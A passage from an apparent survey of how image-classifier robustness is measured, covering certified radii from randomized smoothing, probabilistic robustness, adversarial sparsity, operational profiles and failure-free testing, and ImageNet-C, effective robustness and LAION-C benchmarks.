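But the radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 copies of each image, this classifier would have an average radius of only 0.19. It would need more than 10^29 copies of each image to match the 0.56 of a basic smoothed network. The theorem proves that a useless classifier can get a high average, but this won't happen in practice on ten balanced classes.

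With two classes, this can happen at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right on half of the images, with a classifier that labels every image correctly with a *p*A of 0.9. With σ = 1, which classifier has the higher average certified radius depends on how many noisy copies the evaluator uses.

| Copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with *p*A = 0.9 |
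|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average. At 100,000 it reaches about 1.9, while the other classifier cannot exceed 1.28.

### A record from easy images

Sun and colleagues then set out to raise the average. They made three changes to the basic method of training a network on images with Gaussian noise. Partway through training, they discarded the images that the network most often got wrong under noise, keeping 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.5 and only 58% at σ = 1. Of the remaining images, they showed the network those with larger certified radii more often. They also replaced some of the random noise with equally strong noise that made the network err, so that it could learn something even from very easy images.

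The table compares the result at σ = 0.5 with the basic method and with CAT-RS, the previous best. The last four columns give certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
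| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The new method has the highest average certified radius, although it misclassifies about nine more images in every hundred than the basic method. Its lead over CAT-RS is negligible here but clearer at σ = 1, where the averages are 0.844 and 0.815. On ImageNet, a simpler version achieved between 85% and 97% of the best published methods' improvement over the basic one.

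Discarding hard images alone raised the average to 0.627, which was not enough to set the record, and did not reduce ordinary accuracy compared with the basic method in the same test. Accuracy fell when Sun and colleagues added the specially chosen noise. The experiment therefore supports their broader point, that a method can get the top score by working on easy images, more strongly than it supports the idea that discarding data is a shortcut.

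The record-setting classifier is still the better choice for someone who needs protection at a radius of 1.75, where it certifies nearly five times as many images as the basic method. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they object that the average hides who loses out as a result. They give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average but never learns to recognise certain people.

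The same conflict can arise outside classification. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports that in an experiment on estimating people's ages, more noise increased the average certified radius but made the estimates less accurate.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when everyone uses the same number of noisy copies. When the number varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of *p*A, meaning the share of test images that reach each value from 0.5 to 1. A model counts as better than another only if its share is higher at every value.

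Other people can reuse this distribution. Suppose a company wants to run a smoothed classifier on a small device that can process only 100 noisy copies of each image, and needs a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1 and 99% confidence. An image then needs a *p*A of at least 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' model, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images reach this value, so the company can estimate without running the model that its certified accuracy would be about 31.6%.

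The drawback is that there is often no winner. At σ = 0.5, the record-setting model is the worst of the seven that Sun and colleagues compared when *p*A is below 0.75, and it is the best only at high values of *p*A. The choice of model then depends on which radius the user needs, as it does when robustness curves cross.

Some researchers still use the average certified radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calculates how much it falls when fewer noisy copies are available. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) instead reports certified accuracy, on the grounds that a classifier that always predicts the most common class scores well only if it is also correct. This protection is weak when one class dominates. If 95% of network traffic is harmless, a detector that labels everything harmless has a certified accuracy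 of 95% at any radius that sampling allows.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate, like the definition of local robustness, does not involve the true label. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, every possible image has a certified radius of 0.34, so the radius gives no information about any particular image.

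This classifier would do badly on a test set, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. In use, nobody knows the true label, so an operator who sees a large radius cannot tell whether the answer is correct or the result of an attack. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) grades attacks on smoothed classifiers by the certified radius of the wrong answer. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2024), Cullen, Liu and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and advise keeping certificates confidential.

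A certificate also covers only one norm. An L2 certificate of radius *r* guarantees protection against L-infinity changes only up to *r*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the input. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of about 0.33/255, a twelfth of the usual test radius of 4/255. The same problem occurs with far smaller inputs in the intrusion detection paper. Its certificates have L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, while its L-infinity attacks can have L2 lengths of about 0.19 to 0.26.

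Cullen and colleagues (2025) accept that a partial guarantee is better than none. Their fear that the word "guaranteed" will mislead users concerns how people describe certificates, so careful wording would largely address it.

The argument for certificates is that the alternatives are less reliable. Cohen and colleagues began their work after stronger attacks had broken most of the defences that relied on experiments alone. CLEVER avoids attacks, but its estimate can be too high without any sign of the error. The smoothed classifier labelled 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For those images, no change smaller than 0.5, whether from an existing attack or a future one, can make another label the most probable, apart from the 0.1% sampling risk.

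## Counting failures instead of searching for one

Suppose two networks classify the same photograph correctly. Within the norm ball around it, one network fails on one perturbation in a trillion, and the other fails on one in three. If an attack finds a failure in each, the photograph lowers both networks' robust accuracy equally. But if only random camera noise ever alters the photograph, the first network will almost never make an error, while the second often will. Some researchers therefore estimate how many perturbations cause an error, or how often errors will happen in use.

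### Probabilistic robustness

A network is probabilistically robust at an input *x* if a random perturbation δ, drawn from a stated distribution, causes an error with a probability of at most ρ:

P(*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*) ≤ ρ

Here *y* is the correct label and ρ is the tolerance. Researchers often use the uniform distribution, in which every perturbation in the norm ball is equally likely. Under this distribution, ρ = 0.01 allows the network to fail on up to 1% of the ball.

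Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating the probability that a random perturbation causes an error, instead of asking whether any such perturbation exists. They argue that a network large enough to recognise objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly fail on some perturbation, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. They also object to scores based on the smallest perturbation that causes an error, such as CLEVER, because the size of that perturbation is a poor guide to how common such perturbations are.

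The obvious way to estimate the probability is to try random perturbations and count the errors. But if one perturbation in a trillion causes an error, it takes about a trillion tries to see one. Webb and colleagues instead adapted multi-level splitting, a method that dates from 1951 research on particle transmission. It needs a score *s* that shows how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, *s* is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label, so the network fails when *s* reaches zero. The method works as follows:

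1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute *s* for each.
2. Find the level of *s* that only the top tenth of them reach. A random perturbation reaches this level with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
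5. Set a higher level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

If 10% of the perturbations survive each of the first nine rounds, and 3,000 of the 10,000 in round ten cause an error, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 billion. A failure ten times rarer takes only one more round, while plain sampling would need ten times as many tries. If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report an estimate of zero.

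Multi-level splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that failures existed for 172 of 500 questions about the network and not for the other 328. Multi-level splitting gave the right answer every time, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes per question and, even with 10 billion samples, missed the failures in eight of the 172 cases.

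Any failure the method finds is real. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence, because the random steps might never reach a small pocket of failures if *s* is low all around it. The method also works on networks too large for exact verification. For an image network with about two million weights, each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

Plain sampling is good enough when the errors of interest are common. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times and report a level of average error that the network stays below with 95% probability. They also plot how this level rises with the strength of the noise. Their measure requires only black-box access to the network and little compute, but it can hide rare failures because it averages over all the inputs. On their scale for classifiers,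 a completely wrong answer scores 1, so one such answer among 1,000 handwritten digits adds only 0.001 to an average that was already 0.0137 without noise.

### Training against most perturbations

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) attribute this drop to a small number of rare perturbations, and train networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them.

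For each training image, the method draws random perturbations, computes the network's loss on each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the worst share ρ. In finance, this average is called the conditional value-at-risk. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the losses on ten perturbations are 0.1 eight times, 0.9 once and 2.1 once. Training then reduces the average of the worst two, which is 1.5. The average of all ten is 0.38, so ordinary training on noisy images would do less to reduce the losses on those two. A tolerance of 0.2 would allow the network to fail on both, but the method uses the average of the worst cases because it is easier to minimise than the exact target.

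The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. DALE is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct under 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
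| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Probabilistic training gives the best result in the last column, 5.7 points above DALE, and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point. But under attack, a network trained this way does no better than an undefended one. On MNIST, adversarial training is the better choice. It nearly matches probabilistic training under 99% of perturbations (98.3% against 98.5%), and its robust accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 26.0% for probabilistic training.

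A network can withstand 99% of perturbations and still fail under attack because, in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction. Suppose a flat boundary separates two labels near a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions. A random perturbation from an L2 ball of radius ε moves the image towards the boundary by more than 0.042ε only 1% of the time, and by more than 0.086ε only about once in a million. If the boundary is 0.09ε away, the network meets a failure tolerance of one in a million, but an attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can cross it with a perturbation smaller than a tenth of ε. Randomized smoothing uses the same geometry to turn accuracy under noise into a certified radius, but its noise is much larger than the radius it certifies.

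Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a simple problem with two bell-shaped clusters of data. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness approaches zero for any tolerance above zero, but the accuracy lost by requiring full robustness does not. They present this as an advantage of their definition. It also shows how much weaker the definition is, since even a tiny tolerance lets a model fail on the perturbations an attacker would choose.

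*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) again describes the method as a bridge between average-case and worst-case training. Robey and colleagues found that smaller tolerances in training raised robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 network in the table is at the average-case end of this range.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the adversarial examples around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be 0%, and researchers would call it broken. To detect partial progress of this kind, they measure how much freedom an attack needs before it succeeds, which they call adversarial sparsity. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, they compute it in four steps:

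1. Start from a random perturbation that raises or lowers each of the image's 3,072 values by the full ε.
2. Put the values in random order, and let the attack reverse the change only for the first *m* of them.
3. Find the smallest *m* at which the attack succeeds.
4. Average this number over 100 random starts.

A higher sparsity means that the attack needs more freedom. If adversarial perturbations were scattered evenly among all those that use the full ε, halving their number would raise sparsity by about one. Under this assumption, an undefended network's sparsity of 57 means that about one full-ε perturbation in 10¹⁷ is adversarial.

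Real adversarial perturbations may be very unevenly scattered. Olivier and Raj give the example of a network that fails whenever one pixel value goes up. Half of the random starts already raise that value, so they need no changes. For the other half, the attack goes through the values in random order and reaches that one after 1,536 places on average. The network's sparsity would therefore be about 768, far higher than that of any network they tested, even though it fails on half of all perturbations. Sparsity measures how hard failures are to reach from a random start, and it tracks their number only if they are spread similarly for the networks being compared.

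The next table gives some of their results. They computed sparsity only for images on which the attack succeeds when it can change every value.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 57 |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| ResNet-18, a later variant | 57.5% | 209 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with augmented data | 65.8% | 202 |

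Adversarial training greatly raises sparsity, even on images where it fails to stop the attack. Yet among adversarially trained networks, those with higher robust accuracy often have lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that newer methods mostly remove the last few adversarial examples around images that were already almost robust.

If sparsity is averaged only over the images where attacks succeed, a lower average does not necessarily mean that anything got worse. Suppose a network withstands attacks on 50 of 100 images. On the other 50, sparsity is 400 for 20 images and 200 for 30, an average of 280. If a new method makes the network fully robust on the 20 images with sparsity 400 and changes nothing else, robust accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, but average sparsity falls to 200. Average sparsity is therefore hard to compare between networks that fail on different images.

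The comparison is simpler for defences with a robust accuracy of 0%, because it includes every image. Compressing images as JPEG files raised sparsity in the L-infinity test from 57 to 81, and blurring them slightly raised it to 78. Neither helped in the L2 test. Olivier and Raj conclude that these "broken" defences do block some L-infinity perturbations. But the gain is small compared with that from adversarial training, and compression lowered ordinary accuracy from 88% to 77%. RICAP, a training method that patches together pieces of different pictures, raised sparsity to 105 and ordinary accuracy to 92%, though robust accuracy stayed at zero.

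Measured sparsity also depends on the strength of the attack. A weak attack succeeds only under looser constraints, which makes the measured value too high, so Olivier and Raj adapted their attacks to the compression and blurring. They recommend keeping robust accuracy as the main measure and using sparsity during research.

### Weighting inputs by use

The measures so far describe how a system behaves around a given image, but not how often it will receive similar images. Safety engineers describe that frequency with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. The invented example below compares two sign classifiers in two regions.

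| | Clear weather | Rain | Snow | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of classifier A | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | |
| Error rate of classifier B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% | |
| Share of inputs in the south | 90% | 9% | 1% | A 0.28%, B 0.42% |
| Share of inputs in the north | 70% | 20% | 10% | A 1.27%, B 0.48% |

Classifier A makes fewer errors in the south and classifier B makes fewer in the north, although neither classifier has changed.

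Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined operational profiles with tests of local robustness. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed the method further. They divide the space of inputs into small cells, estimate the probability that a random point in each cell causes an error, and weight each cell by how often inputs fall in it:

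failure rate = Σ (share of inputs in cell *i*) × (error probability in cell *i*)

They demonstrate this on a task in which every input is a point in a square. Points with different labels were always at least 0.004013 apart in their data, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assumed that each cell has only one true label. The average error probability was 0.0030 when all cells counted equally, and 0.0049 when cells were weighted by how often inputs fall in them. The weighted figure is higher because many inputs fall near the boundary between the labels, where the classifier makes most of its errors.

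However, the classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, almost four times the weighted estimate. One likely reason is that most cells contain no labelled data. In those cells, Dong and colleagues take the classifier's most common answer as the true label, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as free of errors. On another dataset, with sparser data, the test error was nearly ten times the estimate (8.0% against 0.83%). With dense data, the figures were much closer (0.79% against 0.52%).

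For images, there are far too many cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test robustness around a sample of images. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and on a real ground robot that reads traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the underwater robot's estimated failure rate. But on the ground robot, it cut a standard measure of detection quality from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can make a system less reliable overall.

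An operational profile also helps developers decide which failures to fix. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers waste much of their effort on adversarial examples that will almost never occur in use. They propose searching for the likely ones.

### Three million tests without a failure

Engineers have long estimated failure rates for other safety software by testing it on inputs drawn from its operational profile. For software that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, they use the probability of failure per demand. If this probability is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

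To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, the test has to be long enough that a system with *p* = 0.000001 would pass it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million tests without a failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule that showing a rate below 10⁻ˣ takes about 3 × 10ˣ failure-free tests for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. For systems that run continuously, hours replace tests, so showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without failure, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

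*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which the owner of a nuclear reactor wanted to show with 99% confidence that its protection software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This requires 4,603 tests without failure, and a simulator could generate realistic demands for them. The target was modest because the reactor had other safety systems, including a simple backup without software.

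Littlewood and Wright asked what should happen if a test fails and engineers fix the fault. Repeating the same test may be too lenient, since even a bad system will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. Under their rule, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must pass another 5,635. If it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version must pass only 2,033 more, because the long run of earlier successes still counts as evidence.

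How hard it is to run three million tests on a neural network depends on where the inputs come from. Noisy copies of a labelled photograph are easy to produce, and their correct answer is already known. New photographs from real use have to be labelled correctly and be independent of each other. A robot that classifies ten images a second processes three million in 83 hours, but neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate tests. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the robot would make an error about every 28 hours. Multi-level splitting can reduce the number of tests only if testers can generate slightly harder versions of an input, which requires a simulator or a mathematical model of the disturbance.

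The test inputs also have to follow the same distribution as future inputs. Ladkin gives the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a rare combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never appeared in the test records but sometimes occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. In another case, a developer was sure that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

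### Accidents and attackers

The main objection to all these probabilities is that attackers do not choose inputs at random. Ladkin points out that someone who knows the combination for the maintenance mode could keep entering it and make the software fail almost continuously. The failure rate measured in testing would not predict this, because the attacker has changed the operational profile.

Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit situations with an effective adversary. In their own experiment, multi-level splitting found failures in seconds that 10 billion random tries had missed. The method needs only the network's scores, not its weights, so an attacker who can see those scores could use it too. Even attackers who only guess can succeed if they are allowed enough attempts, and this applies to language models as well. For example, if a random perturbation works once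 in 1,000 times, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the existence of failures from an attacker's ability to reach them. An input's "escape energy" is the smallest permitted change that takes it to the boundary where the model fails. The "vulnerable mass" at a budget δ is the share of the data whose escape energy is at most δ, so an input with a single adversarial example within that budget counts as much as an input with billions. The plot of vulnerable mass against δ is essentially the robustness curve that Göpfert and colleagues proposed. A separate part of the theory covers whether a particular attack can find a path to the boundary using the information it has. Huang defines these quantities precisely but gives no procedure for computing them on a real network.

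The number of failures can still matter for security when an attacker has little control over the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can produce only some of the perturbations in a norm ball, and may be more likely to succeed if more of the perturbations in the ball are adversarial. Olivier and Raj suggest that partial defences could be useful in such cases. But they tested attacks that could change only random sets of pixels, which do not resemble a sticker, so their results do not show how much a partial defence would help.

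Probabilities fit accidents better, provided the distribution describes real disturbances. Uniform noise in a norm ball is convenient but doesn't resemble rain, dirt on a lens or failing light. For the underwater robot, a useful failure rate would come from images taken in the water where it will work, and would count only errors that could lead to damage. For the face-recognition lock on a stolen phone, the chance that a random image opens it is a poor measure of the risk from a thief who can keep trying and learn from each attempt. The ground robot's designers would need a failure rate for faded signs and a test against deliberate attacks for signs that somebody has altered, since the robot could meet both.

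## ImageNet: corrupted images and newly collected images

A robot that reads traffic signs has to cope with fog, glare and worn paint even if nobody is trying to fool it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers measure how well image classifiers handle such shifts by degrading labeled photographs or collecting new ones. Both methods have usually started from ImageNet.

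### Fifteen corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions are the same for every model, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask designers not to train on them.

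For each corruption *c*, the corruption error of a model *f* is

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σ E(*f*, *s*, *c*) / Σ E(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)

Here E is the share of images misclassified, and both sums run over the five severities *s*. Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to put easy and hard corruptions on the same scale. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

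The choice of AlexNet as the baseline affects how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so a model that makes ten fewer errors per hundred images improves its score by 17.7 points on brightness but only 10.8 on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequencies, but the mCE averages the 15 ratios without taking those frequencies into account. A robot's designers would have to supply the frequencies, as they would for an operational profile. The benchmark also assumes that no corruption changes an image's true label, although Projected Displacement rated some of the severe corruptions as a threat to the label.

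The way the images are stored also affects scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds a second corruption to the first. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested an Inception-v3 network that had been trained on noisy images. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves and 10% accurate on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

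### How accuracy can pass for robustness

A model that makes fewer errors than another on clean images will usually also make fewer on corrupted ones, such as JPEG-compressed images, even if corruption harms both models equally.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on JPEG-compressed images | 60.7% | 46.7% |
| Increase | 17.2 points | 22.8 points |

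Compression added more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. ResNet-50 still looks more robust by corruption error, which is 46.7/60.7, or 77%, but only because its error rate was much lower before compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σ [E(*f*, *s*, *c*) − E(*f*, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, *s*, *c*) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

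ResNet-50's relative corruption error is about 130% under JPEG compression. Its average over all 15 corruptions, the relative mCE, is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the years of progress between the two networks improved accuracy but barely changed robustness itself. Some larger networks did improve on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNeXt-101, for example, scores 62.2% and 80.1%.

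The relative score has the opposite fault. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so its relative error is about zero, the same as a perfectly robust model's.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead compare each model's accuracy under a shift with the accuracy one would expect from its score on the standard test set. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including corruptions, norm-bounded attacks and seven natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure. Another is ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

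Among 78 models trained in the standard way, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fitted a trend line, β, to these models after converting each accuracy *x* to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single percentage point is harder to gain. The effective robustness of a model is its accuracy on the shifted images minus the line's prediction:

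ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The two models in the next table are an example from the paper, with an invented trend line.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 84% | 76% | −8 points |

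Model A has the higher effective robustness, but someone who has to classify the shifted images should choose model B, which gets one more image in every hundred right. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does anything beyond raising accuracy. A method could raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. They consider a method useful only if both numbers are positive.

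### Whether gains against corruptions carry over

Robustness to corruptions and norm-bounded attacks mostly did not predict robustness to natural shifts. Among models that were not trained in the standard way, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For norm-bounded attacks, the correlation was −0.05. These correlations may be low partly because hardly any model was far from the trend line on ImageNetV2, which left little to predict. But the other natural shifts gave similar results, and no single corruption reliably predicted robustness across them.

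Adversarial training did help with one natural shift. In two video datasets, Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame among close neighbours that look alike to people. Adversarially trained models did better than their ordinary accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on the first dataset and 4.9 on the second. But adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that a ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst frames still fell, by 8.5 and 0.7 points. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model improved on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

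Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. EfficientNet-L2, trained using 300 million Google images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the trend line predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. A ResNet-101 trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the models' loss of accuracy is not simply due to harder pictures.

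ImageNet-A needs separate treatment from the other six shifts because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on this test therefore partly reflects how its makers chose the images.

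### Models trained on web data

CLIP, from 2021, seemed to change this. It learns from images and captions collected from the web, without training on ImageNet. It classifies a photograph by finding the class name that fits best. CLIP and similar models had far higher effective robustness than any earlier models.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that which models look robust depends on which test set counts as ordinary. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models did better than expected on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the ordinary test, while the ImageNet models did better than expected when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that is unlike its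 training data. This lowers the score predicted for it on the shifted images, so it looks robust when it beats that prediction.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary test sets, one for each source of training data. The trend line becomes a plane:

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*)

Here *x* and *y* are the two ordinary accuracies, logit is the conversion described above, and expit reverses it. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* are fitted to many models. For models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness over four natural shifts fell from 5.96 points to zero. For YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

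Some of this drop was expected, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models. A better test is the set of downloaded LAION models that they left out of the fit. Their average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

Web training can still be useful when effective robustness is zero. A model that learned to recognise sketches by seeing many of them does recognise sketches, but its success gives little reason to expect the same on images unlike anything in its training data. The corrected measure also requires knowing what a model was trained on, which outsiders cannot know when a company keeps its data private. Shi and colleagues point out that test sets that were unfamiliar to ImageNet models may be quite familiar to models trained on the web.

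### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) object in *LAION-C* that a web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen such corruptions in training. They easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION's data.

Li and colleagues' benchmark uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it in bent vertical line segments. The other four cover it with small patches of other images ("stickers"), cover it with geometric shapes, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken squares in a chessboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. To make a comparison with people practical, they reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen people classified 11,400 images in a laboratory, viewing each for 2.5 seconds. The table gives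 accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Stickers | Chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

The best models now match or beat people on these distortions, which Li and colleagues find reassuring. But the models probably reach their answers differently. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and a model can still guess "boat" from the water still visible. Guessing from the background raises the benchmark score but would be a poor way to detect a pedestrian. Models and people also tended to fail on different images.

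A camera is unlikely to capture a mosaic of other photographs, so a LAION-C score cannot be used to estimate how often a model will fail in use. It is better evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar distortions, but only if the model has not been trained on them. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy on images with the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They ask others not to train on the benchmark.

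ImageNet-C is still a fair guide to which models do well on LAION-C. Across 40 models that did well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about five out of six pairs of models ranked in the same order on both.

### The best models of 2025 and 2026

*DINOv3* (2025) compares leading image models after using ImageNet's labels to train a simple classifier on top of each. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned from images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All columns show accuracy in per cent except the last, where lower is better.

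| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 24.1 |

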